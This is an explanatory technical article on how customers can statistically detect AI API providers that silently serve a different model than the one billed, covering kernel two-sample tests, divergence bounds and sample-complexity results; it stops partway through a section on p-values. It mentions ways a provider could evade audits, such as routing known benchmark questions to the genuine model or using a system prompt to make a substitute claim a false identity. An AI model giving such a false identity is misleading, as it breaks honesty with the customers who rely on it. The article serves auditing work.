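# Detecting silent AI model substitution by API providers with tests on short outputs

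## What is silent model substitution, and what can a customer observe?

Silent model substitution is the practice of selling access to one AI model while answering some or all requests with another, without telling the customer. The models are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. Many companies and researchers rent them because they cannot run them on their own machines. A customer's program sends text, called the prompt, to an API endpoint, a web address that accepts requests in a fixed format. The request names a model, and the provider returns text and a bill. The model named on the bill is the claimed model, and the model that generated the text is the served model. An ordinary reply contains no proof that the two are the same.

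Since 2024, several research groups have built statistical tests to detect when an API serves a different model from the one advertised. The tests have to be statistical because a language model's answers are partly random. They work without access to the provider's systems, often using answers of fifty tokens or fewer. Audits have flagged real endpoints as possible mismatches.

### How a model produces an answer

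A language model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The Llama 3 models, which Meta released for anyone to download, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At each position in the answer the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

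P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the customer can usually choose. These probabilities together form the next-token distribution. The provider's software draws one token from it at random, adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

Temperature (T) controls how much sampling favours the top-scoring token. If the only two candidates have scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%. Always choosing the top-scoring token is called greedy decoding.

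Random draws explain most of the variation between answers to the same prompt, but some remains without them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, attribute this to the other customers' requests that a provider processes in the same batch, and to the different chips and software that handle successive requests. When they sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) kept fluctuating around an average. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran two open models locally with greedy decoding and compared the answers to 100 prompts with those of commercial APIs serving the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, so a customer cannot detect a substitution by checking replies word for word against a correct copy.

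### What a provider might serve instead

A provider can substitute a model from a different family, but a smaller model from the same family is harder to notice. Cai and colleagues give the example of replacing the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with the 70-billion-parameter version. A quantized copy is even closer to the claimed model. It stores the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) at lower precision to save memory and computing time. A provider might also serve an older release or a fine-tuned version (one given further training), or keep the weights unchanged and put a hidden system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the customer's text. The provider may also use the substitute for only a share ρ of requests, called the substitution rate, and answer the rest with the claimed model.

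Providers can make money by substituting a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prices of 16 commercial endpoints in March 2026 ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million input tokens. A reseller who bills at the top of that range and buys at the bottom keeps 99% of the input price. Quantization saves less per request, but the answers stay so close to the original model's that few customers would complain.

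However, many deviations have causes other than cheating. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. In a postmortem quoted by Willison (2025), the company wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs went undetected for weeks and, at the worst point, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It also lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the social network X received answers under a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, attributed these incidents to rogue employees or a bad update.

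Other cases fall in between. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that altered answers without notice when the company suspected distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. According to WinBuzzer (2026), such requests would from then on go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The earlier alterations were deliberate and undisclosed, but their purpose was not to save money. Rerouting can also be open. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model in September 2026, it kept the old model name working and sent those requests to V4.1 Flash, as DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records. A dishonest reseller does the same thing technically, but without announcing it. A test on outputs can detect the difference in behaviour, but finding the reason for it requires other evidence.

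### What the customer can see, and what to compare it with

Many text APIs return nothing useful besides the text, but some also return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position. In their 2025 survey, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20 of them on request. Log-probabilities give a customer much more information than text alone. Suppose the claimed model gives some token a 60% chance and the served model gives it 58%. A customer who counts sampled tokens needs several thousand answers to tell the two apart, but a modest number of log-probabilities, averaged to smooth out fluctuations, may be enough. However, the provider decides whether to return them, and Cai and colleagues note that several large providers removed or restricted a similar feature, a setting for biasing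 token scores, after researchers had used it to reconstruct full next-token distributions.

A customer can learn even more if the provider cooperates. For example, the provider can run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest to the software and weights it has loaded. A provider that secretly substitutes models has little reason to offer this, so most of the research assumes that the customer sees only the model's text output.

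The customer has to compare what they observe with a reference, a trusted source of the claimed model's behaviour. For open-weight models, the best reference is the downloadable weights. An auditor who runs them can draw as many answers as needed and compute the exact probability of any text that the endpoint returns. To do this, the auditor needs suitable hardware and has to guess some of the settings that an honest provider would use.

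Developers of proprietary models such as GPT or Claude do not release the weights, so the reference becomes the developer's official API, as in the work of Fang and colleagues. This works well for checking a reseller, but not for checking the developer. To check the developer, a customer can only compare the API's answers today with answers collected earlier, such as last month.

### Why not ask the model its name, or grade it?

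A customer can easily ask "Which model are you?", and most models have learned to give a name. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to four open models and to quantized copies of them, 500 times each. The answers included the family and the developer but nothing more specific. Fewer than 5% of the answers to direct questions about parameter count or precision were right. The question therefore cannot distinguish a 70-billion-parameter model from a smaller one in the same family. A provider can also easily fake the answer. A system prompt stating that the model was LLaMA, made by Meta, was generally enough to make Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models give the false name.

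A wrong name proves little either, because the genuine model may misname itself. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this self-identification confusion and gives the example of GPT-4 saying it is GPT-3. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) measured how often models do this when identity questions are hidden inside puzzles and stories, with follow-ups if the model evades. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between two successive versions of Kimi. A plain question would presumably produce fewer errors than these adversarial prompts. Krishna and Jain also reached the models through a gateway and took the advertised names as the truth, so a substituted model that named itself correctly would have been counted as claiming a false identity.

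Benchmark scores can expose a gross swap, since a small model will fail questions that a large one answers, but they are poor at detecting subtler changes. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Cai and colleagues measured 78.17% for Llama 3 70B and 77.84% for a copy quantized to 8 bits. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the quantized copy scored higher than the original, 33.21% against 29.55%. One reason, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing*, is that these checks typically use greedy decoding, which looks only at the top token, so they can miss a change in the rest of the distribution. Because the questions are public, a provider can also recognise them and send only those requests to the real model.

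A genuine model can also score badly. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, deeplearning.ai reported that the genuine Claude Fable 5 dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond when its safeguards interfered with the test. An auditor who knew only the published score might well have concluded that someone had swapped the model.

### Stating the question as a test

Gao and colleagues replaced these informal checks with a two-sample test, a standard tool for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and a maximum answer length. Write π(x) for the probability of drawing prompt x, P(y|x) for the probability that the reference gives answer y to it, and Q(y|x) for the same probability at the endpoint. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is

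H₀: π(x)P(y|x) = π(x)Q(y|x) for every prompt x and every answer y.

If the auditor never uses a prompt x, π(x) is zero, so both sides of the equation are zero. The hypothesis therefore covers only behaviour on the chosen prompts, up to the chosen length. A model that differs only on other prompts or beyond that length still satisfies it.

Two rates describe how good such a test is. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an endpoint that serves the claimed model, and the auditor sets a limit for it in advance, commonly 5%. Power is the probability of flagging an endpoint that substitutes another model. An auditor needs both rates to judge a test, since a test that never flags an endpoint has no false alarms but also no power. Fang and colleagues treat the false-alarm rate as the more important of the two because flagging an endpoint means accusing a business of fraud. With a 5%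 limit, an auditor who checks 100 endpoints that all serve the claimed model should expect about five false alarms.

Power also depends on the query budget, the number of requests the auditor can make, and on how different the substitute is. A claim that a test "detects substitution" is therefore of little use without a stated substitute, substitution rate and query budget.

Strict equality with one reference is also a demanding standard, because providers choose their own temperatures, cutoffs for unlikely tokens and default system prompts, often without documenting them. Each choice changes the output, so *API-TAIL* (2026) tests against a composite null, a hypothesis that allows a range of honest configurations.

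Researchers use similar tools for three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- **Equality testing** compares an endpoint with a reference for the claimed model. A rejection means that the two differ on the test prompts. It does not name the substitute.
- **Change detection** compares an endpoint with its own past. A provider who served a cheap model from the first day, and never touched it again, will pass every time, while an announced upgrade will set off the alarm.
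- **Identification** picks the likeliest model from a list. The auditor collects answers from many known models in advance and trains a classifier on them, as the tools LLMmap and GateScope do. A model missing from the list cannot come out under its right name.

Identification is attractive because it can name the substituted model, but it is weak against near copies. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to separate full-precision models from their quantized versions and got accuracies of about 50%, no better than guessing, though earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% between different models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of unofficial resellers, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat a difference from the official API as evidence only of a difference. They refer to substitution only where an endpoint's answers match a specific other model,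 and even then they treat the match as supporting evidence rather than proof and draw no conclusion about intent.

### Why testers want short outputs

Providers charge by the token, so running a test every hour on many endpoints can become expensive. In a 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues calculated the cost of checking one endpoint hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 rates. Their method, which reads the log-probabilities of a single output token, would cost $0.14. Gao and colleagues' test, which uses 25 prompts and 50-token answers, would cost $146, and a 100-question algebra benchmark would cost $332. Output length explains only part of the difference, since the cheapest method also uses a single tiny prompt and needs log-probabilities that most endpoints do not return. Short answers are also faster, because a model generates tokens one after another.

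Short outputs also make the statistics simpler. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a one-token answer has 128,256 possible values, but only a few are at all likely. The auditor can count how often each one appears and compare the counts with the reference. At 50 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible answers. Two samples of a few hundred answers may contain no duplicates even when they come from the same model, so counting whole answers can't show whether the models differ. The auditor must instead choose a measure of similarity between texts, and the test can detect only differences that affect that measure. Each token also depends on the ones before it, which complicates the analysis considerably, so Chauvin and colleagues restricted their 2026 theory to the first output token.

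## What can short fragments reveal in principle?

Short answers are cheap to collect, but each one contains little information about the model that produced it. Information theory quantifies how little, and this sets limits on every possible test. The limits depend on how far apart the claimed model and the served model are. There are two standard ways to measure that distance.

### Total variation distance and KL divergence

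Let P be the distribution of the claimed model's answers to a prompt, and Q the distribution of the served model's answers. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. It equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. One such event is "the test raises an alarm", so a test that looks at a single answer cannot have a power that exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than TV(P, Q). The difference between power and false-alarm rate is called the test's advantage. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017), in *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, describe the same limit as a guessing game. Someone picks P or Q with a fair coin and draws one sample from it, and a player guesses which distribution it came from. Even the best player errs with probability ½(1 − TV).

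The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence between two output distributions, P and Q, is zero only if they are identical, and swapping them usually changes its value. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If the claimed model answers a prompt with "yes" 60% of the time and the served model does so 58% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no", the total variation distance is 0.02 and the KL divergence is about 0.0008 nats.

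KL divergence suits text because it adds up over tokens. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum:

log [P(y₁…yₖ)/Q(y₁…yₖ)] = Σᵢ log [P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)/Q(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)].

Averaging both sides over answers drawn from P gives the chain rule. The divergence between whole answers equals the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position. If the average per token is δ, k tokens have a divergence of kδ. Divergences also add across independent queries, so m queries of k tokens each have a total divergence of mkδ.

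Total variation distance has no such rule. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason practitioners usually measure KL divergence instead. But KL divergence is infinite if P gives some probability to an answer that Q never gives. This happens, for instance, if the reference samples from the 30 most likely tokens and the endpoint from the 20 most likely, even though a reader would hardly notice the difference.

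### The limit on any test that sees k tokens

Pinsker's inequality links the two measures: TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2). Putting kδ in place of D gives the limit for a single fragment of k tokens:

advantage ≤ √(kδ/2).

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a version of this for fragments taken from the middle of long documents. An observer sees the beginning of a document of n tokens and then the next k tokens, which come either from the true source or from a model. Theorem 3 bounds the observer's advantage, averaged over all positions in the document, by √(kD/2n), where D is the divergence between whole documents. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to each window of k tokens and then the chain rule inside it. Each token falls into at most k windows, so the windows' divergences sum to at most kD. With D = nδ, the bound is again √(kδ/2).

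Suppose δ is 0.001 nats, a little more than in the yes-or-no example, and the auditor reads 30 tokens. The advantage is then at most √(0.015), or about 0.12. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has at most 17% power, so a single fragment is nearly useless for detecting such a substitute.

If the auditor sends enough queries, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), gives a tighter bound than Pinsker's. Pinsker's bound reaches 1 at a divergence of 2 nats and gives no information beyond that point, while the Bretagnolle-Huber bound always stays below 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at 1.594 nats, above which Bretagnolle-Huber is tighter. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) states both inequalities for n independent samples, where D is n times the divergence of one sample.

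A test's false-alarm and missed-substitution rates add up to at least 1 − TV. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality implies that this sum is at least ½e^(−D). For the rates to sum to 0.1, say 5% each, D must be at least log 5, about 1.61 nats. Each 30-token query contributes 0.03 nats, so the auditor needs at least 54 independent queries. (The unsimplified inequality raises the minimum to 56.) If the substitute is a hundred times closer, with δ = 0.00001, the minimum is about 5,400.

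These figures are minimums even for an auditor who knows the exact probabilities of both models. For a given average divergence per token, they depend only on the total number of tokens, so 1,620 one-token queries would work as well as 54 queries of 30 tokens. The limits apply only to sampled text, not to log-probabilities.

Honest endpoints can also be this far apart. Price and colleagues ran the same weights of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. They estimated a total variation distance of 0.586 at a length of 500 tokens, which fell to 0.363 when they changed only how many texts they scored at once. By Pinsker's inequality, these distances require average divergences of at least 0.0014 and 0.0005 nats per token, respectively. A substitute with δ = 0.001 may therefore be no further from the reference than an honest provider who runs different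 software.

### What next-token training does to the signal

Language models are trained to minimise next-token loss, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the token that came next in the training text. Per document, this loss equals the KL divergence from the training text to the model plus a constant. Training therefore reduces this divergence, which limits what an observer can learn from short fragments.

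Cao and Vempala's main theorem turns this into a guarantee for recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text token by token and stores what it needs in a fixed-size memory. For any given window length k, maximum observer size and running time, and tolerance ε, minimising next-token loss at a suitable model size produces a model whose output no such observer can tell from the training text with an advantage above ε. Trying two model sizes is enough with probability at least 0.9. The required model size grows polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the observer, and does not depend on document length.

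The proof starts by supposing that some observer has advantage α. One could then correct the model by lowering the probability of the continuations that the observer flags. The corrected model would be slightly larger, and its loss would be lower by at least α²/4k per token. So if no slightly larger model can reduce the loss by that much, no such observer exists. For 30-token windows and an advantage of 0.1, the guaranteed improvement is only about 0.00008 nats per token.

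An auditor will therefore find it hard to tell two models apart from short fragments if both were trained well enough on the same text. If each model's output is within ε of the training text for a given observer, that observer can separate the models by at most 2ε. This applies most directly to distillation, where the substitute is trained on the claimed model's output.

Commercial models rarely meet these conditions. Developers train on different data and fine-tune towards different styles, so their models do not approximate a common target. They also use transformers rather than recurrent networks, and nobody trains to a true minimum. Cao and Vempala note that the model in their construction may need running time exponential in k. The theorem also averages over beginnings from the training text, so it does not cover an auditor who sends strange prompts. Two models can agree closely on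 ordinary text and still differ greatly after a particular odd prompt.

### Windows that hide the difference

Besides a low average divergence, an auditor may face a difference that is large but spread across more text than a fragment contains. Suppose one source of bits flips a fair coin for every bit. A second source flips a fair coin for only the first k bits, then sets each new bit to the parity of the previous k (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise). If k = 3 and the first three bits are 1, 0, 0, the next five are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

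A fair coin and the parity source both produce all 2ᵏ patterns of k consecutive bits with equal probability, so an observer limited to k-bit windows has no advantage over guessing, however many independent windows they collect. With k + 1 bits, the coin produces all 2ᵏ⁺¹ patterns, but the parity source produces only the half with an even number of ones. The total variation distance therefore rises from 0 to ½, and an observer can identify the coin from ten independent windows with probability 1023/1024.

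The example is artificial, since real substitutes do not differ from the original model so neatly. But it shows that two models can match on windows of 30 tokens and still differ on windows of 31, so identical statistics on short fragments do not prove that the models are the same or nearly the same.

### Choosing the context

The parity source escapes detection only because the observer does not see what came before the window. An auditor who can supply the context needs just one token of output per query. They send k bits as the prompt and ask for the next one. The parity source always returns the parity of those bits, while the coin matches it half the time. Over five queries, the coin has about a 3% chance of matching every time. Cao and Vempala's observer, who sees the beginning of the document, would also succeed with a window of one token.

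A one-token test can in principle detect any substitution between models that behave differently, provided that the auditor finds a context after which their next-token distributions differ. At least one such context must exist. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so two models with the same next-token distribution after every context would also have the same distribution over whole texts.

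A difference between two models can be hard to detect if it appears only in rare contexts. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) is about the further training of models, but it proves a limit that also applies here. Suppose two models behave identically except after certain contexts, and the auditor always lets the model write from the start. Then q runs can separate the models by at most q times the probability that a run reaches one of those contexts. Log-probabilities do not raise this limit, because they describe only the contexts that the run visited.

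Rege illustrates the gap with a model that has a secret string. As long as the text so far matches the beginning of the string, the next secret token is somewhat more likely than the others. After the first mismatch, all tokens are equally likely. If the string has 50 tokens, the vocabulary has two, and the secret token has a probability of 60%, it takes at least 25 billion runs from the start to tell apart two such models that differ only in the last secret token, with a success rate of two thirds. An auditor who can extend the context one token at a time needs far fewer samples. By Rege's formula, 346 samples at each of the 50 positions, or 17,300 in total, are enough to recover the whole string with 95% probability.

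The auditor succeeds here because each step of the path gives a hint about the next. If a model changed its behaviour only after a random password, there would be no hints, and the auditor would have to guess the password. Ordinary substitution is usually much easier to detect because different weights shift the probabilities after almost every context. Most prompts therefore contain some signal, and the auditor's practical task is to find those that contain the most.

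### How many samples an unknown substitute requires

The minimum of 54 queries assumed an auditor who knew which substitute to look for. Usually the auditor has only the reference and wants to detect any substitute at all. Statisticians have studied this problem for general distributions over N possible outcomes. The task is to tell whether two distributions are identical or at least ε apart in total variation distance, and the answer depends on what the auditor knows about the reference:

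- **Identity testing** applies when the auditor knows the reference distribution exactly, as with downloadable weights. It takes about √N/ε² samples from the endpoint, the rate that Blanca, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling*, give as the established optimum.
- **Closeness testing** applies when the auditor can only sample from the reference too, as with an official API. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the larger of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √N/ε² is necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor.

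Both need far fewer samples than learning the endpoint's full distribution. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) notes that this naive approach takes a number of samples proportional to N, and *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) gives the number as about N/ε². The table shows the sample counts from these formulas for ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

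| What the auditor observes | Possible outcomes N | Identity | Closeness | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 20 candidates | 20 | 450 | 450 | 2,000 |
| One token, full Llama 3 vocabulary | 128,256 | 36,000 | 55,000 | 13 million |
| 30 tokens, 20 candidates each | 10³⁹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10⁴¹ |

A large vocabulary makes substitution harder to detect because the differences between the models can be spread across rare tokens. Suppose the substitute shifts a little probability between thousands of tokens that each appear once in 100,000 answers. In a small sample, almost all of these tokens appear once or not at all, whichever model is answering, so samples from the two models look alike. The test needs repeated tokens, which begin to appear after about √N samples for a vocabulary of N tokens. This is the same reason that a group of a few dozen people often contains a shared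 birthday.

These rates describe the worst case, a flat distribution, but next-token distributions are rarely that flat. Wolfer and Kontorovich cite a sharper result for identity testing, which replaces √N with (Σ pᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2), where pᵢ is the reference's probability for token i. For a uniform distribution over Llama 3's vocabulary, both expressions equal about 358. If 20 tokens share 99% of the probability equally and the rest of the vocabulary shares the last 1%, the new expression falls to about 11. Providers often cut off the tail. For example, Price and colleagues mention that Qwen's developers recommend sampling from only the top 20 tokens of a vocabulary of 151,643.

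Auditors can make false accusations much rarer with relatively few extra samples. In the closeness test of *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), cutting the allowed error probability from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the two terms of the sample size that depend on the vocabulary size N by only 1.4 and 1.7. A third term triples, but it does not grow with the vocabulary. None of these tests offers guarantees for endpoints that differ from the reference by less than ε. Tolerant testing addresses those cases but requires more samples.

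The numbers in the last row of the table make testing whole answers infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows how to apply identity tests to text of unlimited length by truncating it to a finite set of strings. However, the method requires the reference to be a weighted automaton, a much simpler generator than a language model, and the finite set is still enormous.

Auditors can avoid exponential growth in the number of queries by choosing the context. Blanca and colleagues use the chain rule to show that if two distributions over n tokens have a total divergence of ε, the divergence at a random position, after a random beginning, is ε/n on average. The auditor picks a random position, lets the endpoint write the text up to that point, and repeatedly sends this text back as the context for a single token. The auditor then compares the returned tokens with the reference's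 exact probabilities and repeats the procedure at other random positions. The number of queries grows roughly as n/ε. However, the bound also grows as the smallest nonzero token probability shrinks, and language models have large vocabularies in which some tokens have very small probabilities. An alternative bound depends on that smallest probability only logarithmically, but it grows as n²/ε² and with the square root of the vocabulary size.

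Price and colleagues go further and estimate the size of the distance. Using tokens sampled after chosen contexts, their method takes about n²K/ε² queries, where n is the number of tokens in the text, K is the largest number of tokens that can come next, and ε is the error. Using exact log-probabilities, it takes about n/ε². For n = 30, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 1.8 million queries compared with 3,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The log-probability method samples texts from one model, computes each text's probability under both models, and averages how far the second probability falls short of the first.

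### Many short runs or one long one

All of these counts assume that the auditor can start again for every sample, which an API allows because each request is a new run. Research on Markov chains shows how much restarting helps. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A language model is formally a Markov chain if the state is all the text in its context window, but it has far too many states for the formulas below to give usable figures.

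Daskalakis and colleagues asked how long a tester must watch a single run of an unknown Markov chain to tell whether it matches a known one, if the tester can't choose the starting state or restart the run. Sometimes no length is enough. They describe two chains on seven states, each split into a group of four and a group of three with no path between the groups. The chains follow different rules in the group of four but the same rules in the group of three, so if the run starts in the group of three, the tester can never detect the difference.

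If the run can reach every state, the number of steps needed depends on how often it does. For symmetric chains, in which moving from state i to state j is as likely as the reverse, the test by Daskalakis and colleagues needs about n/ε steps for n states, plus a term that grows with the time it takes to reach the least accessible state. They define ε using a distance designed for long runs, and this distance is zero for the pair of chains above. *Testing Markov Chains Without Hitting* (Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett, 2019) removes the extra term by testing groups of well-connected states separately, so the run no longer has to visit every state. This test needs about n/ε⁴ steps, which grows faster as ε shrinks.

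Wolfer and Kontorovich drop the symmetry requirement and measure the difference at the state where it is largest. For a chain of d states they need about

(1/π*) · max{√d/ε², t_mix}

steps, where π* is the long-run share of time that the reference chain spends in its rarest state, and t_mix is the number of steps it takes to forget where it started. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds. The √d/ε² is the cost of an identity test on one state's next-step distribution, and dividing by π* accounts for the wait until the rarest state has come up often enough. With 100 states, ε = 0.1 and a rarest state that occurs once in 10,000 steps, a single run needs about 10 million steps, provided that the chain mixes quickly. An auditor who could place the chain in any state would need about 1,000 steps for each, or 100,000 for all of them.

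A long answer from an API starts in one context, and the served model determines where it goes from there. If two models differ on program code but agree on cooking, even a very long recipe will not distinguish them. Many short requests with different prompts let the auditor choose which contexts to examine. Splitting the output this way doesn't lower the KL count, which depends only on the total number of tokens. However, the auditor pays for a prompt with every request, which favours contexts that are short as well as informative.

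## How do tests on a few dozen tokens per answer work?

Answers of 30 or 50 tokens almost never repeat, so an auditor has to simplify them before comparing two models. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues compare answers position by position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduces each answer to a single number.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

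Model Equality Testing uses a distance between distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed it for comparing samples of almost any kind of data, including gene measurements and graphs. They start with a set of functions, each of which turns an observation into a number. For text, one function might return 1 if the answer begins with "The" and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the share of answers that begin that way. The MMD is the largest difference in average that any function in the set produces between distributions P and Q:

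MMD = max over f of (E_P[f(y)] − E_Q[f(y)]).

Here E_P is the average over answers drawn from P, and E_Q the average over answers drawn from Q.

An auditor does not have to search through the functions one by one. Gretton and colleagues choose a set of functions that comes from a kernel, a formula k(y, y′) that measures how similar two observations are. For such a set, the square of the MMD depends only on average similarities:

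MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are independent answers from P, and z and z′ are independent answers from Q. The first two terms are the average similarities within each source, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sources. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If they differ in a way that affects the kernel, answers resemble others from their own source more than they resemble answers from the other source, and the result is positive.

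Gao and colleagues use "MMD" to mean the squared quantity. They estimate it by averaging the kernel over all pairs of sampled answers, except pairs of an answer with itself. The kernel is zero for answers to different prompts, so only pairs of answers to the same prompt contribute. With ten answers per prompt from each source, each prompt gives 45 pairs within each sample and 100 between the samples.

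### The Hamming kernel

The Hamming kernel, which worked best for Gao and colleagues, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It is named after the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The auditor pads any answer shorter than the maximum length with a special token.

Suppose that each letter is a token, and that the reference answers "AB" twice while the endpoint answers "AC" twice. The two reference answers agree at 2 positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. A reference answer and an endpoint answer agree only at the first position, so the average similarity between the samples is 1. The estimated MMD is

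2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

If all four answers were "AB", the estimate would be 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0. The estimate can be negative, although the true value cannot. If each source returned one "AB" and one "AC", the average similarity would be 1 within each sample and 1.5 between them, which gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −1. The estimate is unbiased, so for two identical models it averages to zero over many repeated samples.

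With this kernel, the true MMD for a single prompt has a simple form. It adds up the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position:

MMD = Σᵢ Σᵥ [P(yᵢ = v) − Q(yᵢ = v)]²,

where i runs over the positions and v over the vocabulary. In the example, the reference has "B" in the second position every time and the endpoint never does, which adds 1. The reverse is true for "C", which adds another 1, for a total of 2.

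The Hamming kernel can miss some differences between models because the formula uses only how often each token appears at each position, not which tokens occur together. Suppose the claimed model writes "hot day" half the time and "cold night" the other half, while the served model writes "hot night" half the time and "cold day" the other half. Each word appears in its position half the time in both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer, and collecting more samples would not help. Gao and colleagues prove this limitation in general and call their measure a pseudo-metric, a distance that can be zero between distributions that differ.

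The kernel can also exaggerate trivial differences, because one extra token at the start of an answer shifts all the later ones out of alignment. Zhu and colleagues saw this when they audited an API for Mistral 7B that dropped the space at the beginning of each answer. The Hamming test flagged the API in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after they restored the space.

### Why more sensitive kernels do worse on small samples

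Some kernels have no such blind spot. With these universal kernels, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gao and colleagues tried two of them:

- **The exact-match kernel** is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise.
- **The all-substrings kernel** takes every possible string, multiplies the number of times it occurs in one answer by the number of times it occurs in the other, and adds up the products.

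On the toy example, the exact-match kernel gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The all-substrings kernel gives 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4, because "AB" and "AC" each contain three substrings ("A", "B" and "AB" in the case of "AB") and share only "A".

Real answers usually give the exact-match kernel no matches to count. If no two 50-token answers are the same, every similarity is 0, and so is the estimated MMD, whichever model is answering.

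The all-substrings kernel does register partial overlap, but it faces a trade-off described by Gretton and colleagues. The set of functions used to compare two distributions must be rich enough to reveal any difference between them, yet restricted enough for the estimate to settle quickly as the sample grows. The all-substrings kernel covers every string that could occur, and most strings are so rare that they add mainly noise in a small sample. The Hamming kernel uses only one frequency for each token at each position, and it is much faster to compute. The all-substrings test was so slow that Gao and colleagues had to cut its number of simulations from 100 to 20.

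The Hamming test can be much more powerful than the exact-match test. With prompts from Wikipedia in five languages, it detected a 4-bit quantized copy 93% of the time, compared with 5% for the exact-match test. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the gap was smaller (100% and 77%), presumably because short pieces of code are more often identical. Gao and colleagues also kept the number of answers at 250 and increased their length from 1 to 50 tokens. Traditional tests that count whole answers gained a little power up to about five tokens and then lost most of it, while the Hamming test kept the most power.

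They also tried a kernel based on the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. It should handle shifted text better, but against a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B it had only 15% power, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel. The formula probably explains much of the gap. The similarity is e^(−d) for a distance of d, so two answers ten edits apart have a similarity of about 0.00005. For answers of 50 tokens, this is almost the same as requiring an exact match.

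The Hamming kernel was the weaker choice in one case, when Gao and colleagues compared models at full 32-bit precision with the same models at 16 bits. As they raised the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 100, other tests reached full power, while the Hamming test improved only slowly. They conclude that the two precisions differ in ways that token frequencies by position barely reflect. Missing this difference does little harm, because serving a model at 16 bits is common and widely accepted, but it shows that the blind spot occurs with real models as well as in invented examples.

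### From a distance to a p-value

Even an honest endpoint will rarely give an estimate of exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large the estimate could be by chance. The permutation procedure answers this using only the answers already collected:

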